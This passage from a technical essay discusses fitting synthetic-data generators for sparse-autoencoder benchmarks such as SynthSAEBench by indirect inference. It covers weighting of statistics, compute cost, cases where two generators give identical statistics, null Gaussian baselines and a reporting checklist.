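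With thousands of latents, the researcher can't match each one to a feature in the generator. They can instead compare summary statistics, such as the distribution of latent frequencies, the overlaps between decoder directions, the share of dead latents and the explained variance. Gourieroux and colleagues allow more statistics than settings to estimate. Using fewer statistics than settings usually doesn't work, because two statistics can't determine ten settings.

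The search then minimises a weighted distance:

(M̄(θ) − M_real)ᵀ W (M̄(θ) − M_real)

Here M_real contains the statistics of the SAE trained on the language model, M̄(θ) is the average of the same statistics over several SAEs trained on synthetic data, and the matrix W sets how much each difference counts. Suppose explained variance has a standard deviation of 0.002 across training runs, and the share of dead latents has one of 0.02. A difference of 0.01 is then five standard deviations for explained variance but half of one for dead latents. If W divides each squared difference by that statistic's variance, the two differences contribute 25 and 0.25, whereas without weighting they would contribute equally.

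Drovandi relays advice that a statistic should respond strongly to the settings but vary little between datasets simulated with the same settings. The order of SAE designs on SynthSAEBench is a poor choice by this standard because it hardly depends on the generator's settings. For the same reason, a researcher couldn't use the benchmark's scores to estimate the rank of the correlations.

#### Cost

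Each trial setting of the generator requires training new SAEs. Finding out which way to adjust ten settings requires 11 versions of the generator, a baseline and one for each changed setting. With five SAEs per version and 20 minutes per SAE, one step takes about 18 GPU hours and 20 steps take about 370. That is feasible for a model the size of Pythia-160m. But Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per SAE on larger models, and at that rate one step would take 660 hours.

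Training fewer SAEs per version makes the estimate noisier. *A Note on Simulation-Based Inference by Matching Random Features* (2021) reports that using s simulations per trial setting multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + 1/s, so one simulation doubles the variance and five increase it by 20%. The estimate is also more precise when the auxiliary model, here the SAE, is closer to the truth. A poor SAE can therefore be used, but a better one needs less data.

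Drovandi describes a shortcut by Gallant and Tauchen that fits the auxiliary model only once. To apply it here, a researcher would train an SAE on the language model's activations, run synthetic activations through it and calculate how further training on them would change its parameters. If the synthetic data match the real data, the parameters should not change on average. For example, the SAE's constant vector stays the same only if the reconstruction errors average to zero.

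This shortcut works poorly with current generators because their directions are random. An SAE trained on a language model would reconstruct the synthetic activations poorly even if every frequency and magnitude were right. The researcher would also have to fit the directions, which are about 12.6 million numbers for SynthSAEBench. Training a new SAE each time avoids this because the new SAE can learn whatever directions the generator uses.

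Another difficulty is that features either fire or don't. In *Generalized Indirect Inference for Discrete Choice Models*, Bruins, Duffy and colleagues (2015) point out that when outcomes are discrete, the distance changes in steps as the settings change, so methods that follow its slope don't work. If a researcher reuses the same million random draws and raises a feature's frequency from 1% to 1.00001%, most likely no firing changes and the slope is zero. Bruins and colleagues smooth out the steps, which a researcher could do here by letting features near their threshold fire partially. The researcher could instead use a search method that doesn't need a slope.

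#### When two generators give the same answer

The method finds the true settings only if different settings give different SAE statistics. *A Note on Simulation-Based Inference by Matching Random Features* states this as a condition that M can be inverted. The parent and child violate it:

| | Hierarchical generator | Exclusive generator |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Parent (10%), child (4%) | Parent without child (6%), parent with child (4%) |
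| Firing together | Child always with parent | Never |
| Vectors produced | (1, 0) on 6%, (1, 1) on 4% | (1, 0) on 6%, (1, 1) on 4% |
| Statistics of an absorbing SAE | 6% and 4%, never together | 6% and 4%, never together |

Both generators match the language model equally well. Changing the SAE's width, L0 or design wouldn't help tell them apart, because their activations are the same. Any SAE would learn the same thing from either generator, apart from chance differences.

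Labelled text can distinguish the two generators. If annotators find the parent concept on 10% of tokens, the hierarchical generator has a feature with that frequency and the exclusive one doesn't. The researcher can add the labelled frequency to the list of statistics. With 10,000 independently sampled tokens, its standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so the exclusive generator's 6% is about 13 standard errors away. With 100 tokens, the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence against the exclusive generator.

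This use of labels assumes that the concept corresponds to a single feature. Someone who prefers the exclusive generator could say that annotators mark a token as "parent" whenever either of its two features fires, which also happens on 10% of tokens. The researcher can't rule this out from the counts and has to argue that the model uses the parent as one variable, for instance by editing activations and observing the model's behaviour.

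The tie is exact only because the magnitudes are constant. If the parent's and child's magnitudes vary independently, the hierarchical generator scatters the samples that contain both features around (1, 1), while the exclusive generator places the corresponding samples on a line through the origin. An absorbing SAE has only one active latent for these samples. It reconstructs points on the line perfectly, but its average squared error on the scattered points would be about 0.25 if each magnitude had a standard deviation of 0.5. Reconstruction error could then distinguish the two generators without labels.

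When several generators fit equally well and no other evidence distinguishes them, the researcher can keep them all. *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) does this for economic models by testing each candidate setting instead of looking for a single best one. An absorbing SAE's F1 for the parent feature is 0.75 on the hierarchical generator and 1 on the exclusive one, so without labels the researcher would report a range from 0.75 to 1.

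The builders of the five published generators didn't use indirect inference, a method from statistics. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite SAE behaviour as proof that SynthSAEBench's data are realistic, but a researcher who has fitted a generator to that behaviour can't do the same. The researcher could instead fit the generator to SAEs with an L0 of 25, for example, and check whether it predicts how SAEs with an L0 of 100 behave.

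### Comparing rival forms of data

Adjusting the settings can't fix a generator that has the wrong form. If there are more statistics than settings and even the best fit leaves a clear difference, the form is suspect. The researcher can then compare how SAEs train on rival forms of data, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose for future work. One of their planned versions replaces strict exclusion between siblings with a softer rule that has siblings share a fixed total strength.

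Suppose that a concept such as the time of day lies on a circle instead of along one direction. If only one latent may fire at a time, an SAE has to cover the circle with latents that point in different directions:

| Latents on the circle | Average squared error, as a share of the squared radius |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |

Each doubling of the number of latents reduces the error to about a quarter, however many there already are. A single linear feature needs only one latent, and adding more doesn't reduce the error. A researcher could therefore train SAEs of several widths on a language model and on both kinds of synthetic data, and compare how the error falls as width increases. But a linear generator with a long tail of rare features would also let wider SAEs keep improving. The comparison is fair only if the researcher first fits each generator as well as possible,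 so that neither matches the language model poorly merely because its frequency law was badly chosen.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that scoring an SAE on curved data is harder. A circle, for example, has no single true direction for a latent to match. The comparison is still possible because it uses only the SAEs' behaviour.

### Generators without sparse features

A null generator produces data that contain no sparse features. The simplest one draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the language model's activations. If an SAE statistic is the same on these data as on the real activations, it provides no information about features, and the researcher shouldn't calibrate to it.

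An SAE finds apparent features even in data that has no sparse features. For example, a latent that fires when the activation along its direction is more than two standard deviations above the mean will fire on 2.3% of normally distributed samples, with an average strength of about 2.4 standard deviations. A researcher could copy both numbers into a generator and create a sparse feature that the original data didn't have.

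Null data also provide a baseline for the distance in indirect inference. If a generator with 16,384 tuned features reproduces an SAE's statistics no better than a normal distribution does, its features don't help explain those statistics. Doing better than the normal distribution still wouldn't prove that there are sparse features, because clusters of activations could produce the same improvement. A stricter null generator would include clusters.

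Researchers have used related controls more often to judge SAEs than to judge generators. For example, Korznikov and colleagues tested partly random SAEs and found that about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability even when the encoder was random. The random networks in Karvonen and colleagues' chess and Othello experiments aren't true nulls, because they still pass on patterns in their input. Gaussian and shuffled activations, which Finlayson and colleagues used, are closer to true nulls, but Finlayson and colleagues didn't train SAEs on them.

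### A checklist for reporting

Readers can judge whether a test is circular only if they know where its numbers came from. For each setting, a paper should report:

- the value, and the range over which the authors tested their conclusions;
- the source, such as a guess, a limit on computing time, raw activations, word counts, labels or an SAE, with the model, layer and text;
- for anything taken from an SAE, its design, width and L0, and whether the authors borrowed a number or only the shape of a curve;
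- any known SAE error that could have distorted the value, and whether the test is meant to detect that same error;
- which measurements the authors fitted, and which they held back before they began.

Three entries for SynthSAEBench might look like this:

| Setting | Value | Source | Range tested | SAE error that could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation length | Mean 28, standard deviation 5 | Measured in layer 10 of Pythia-160m | None | None |
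| Strength of correlations | 0.1 | Guess | 0 to 0.25 | None |
| Exponent of the frequency law | 0.5 | No reason given; one of three works cited for the power law fits SAE latents | None | Missed rare features |

Of the three, the exponent most needs further work, because it determines how many features are rare enough for an SAE to miss.
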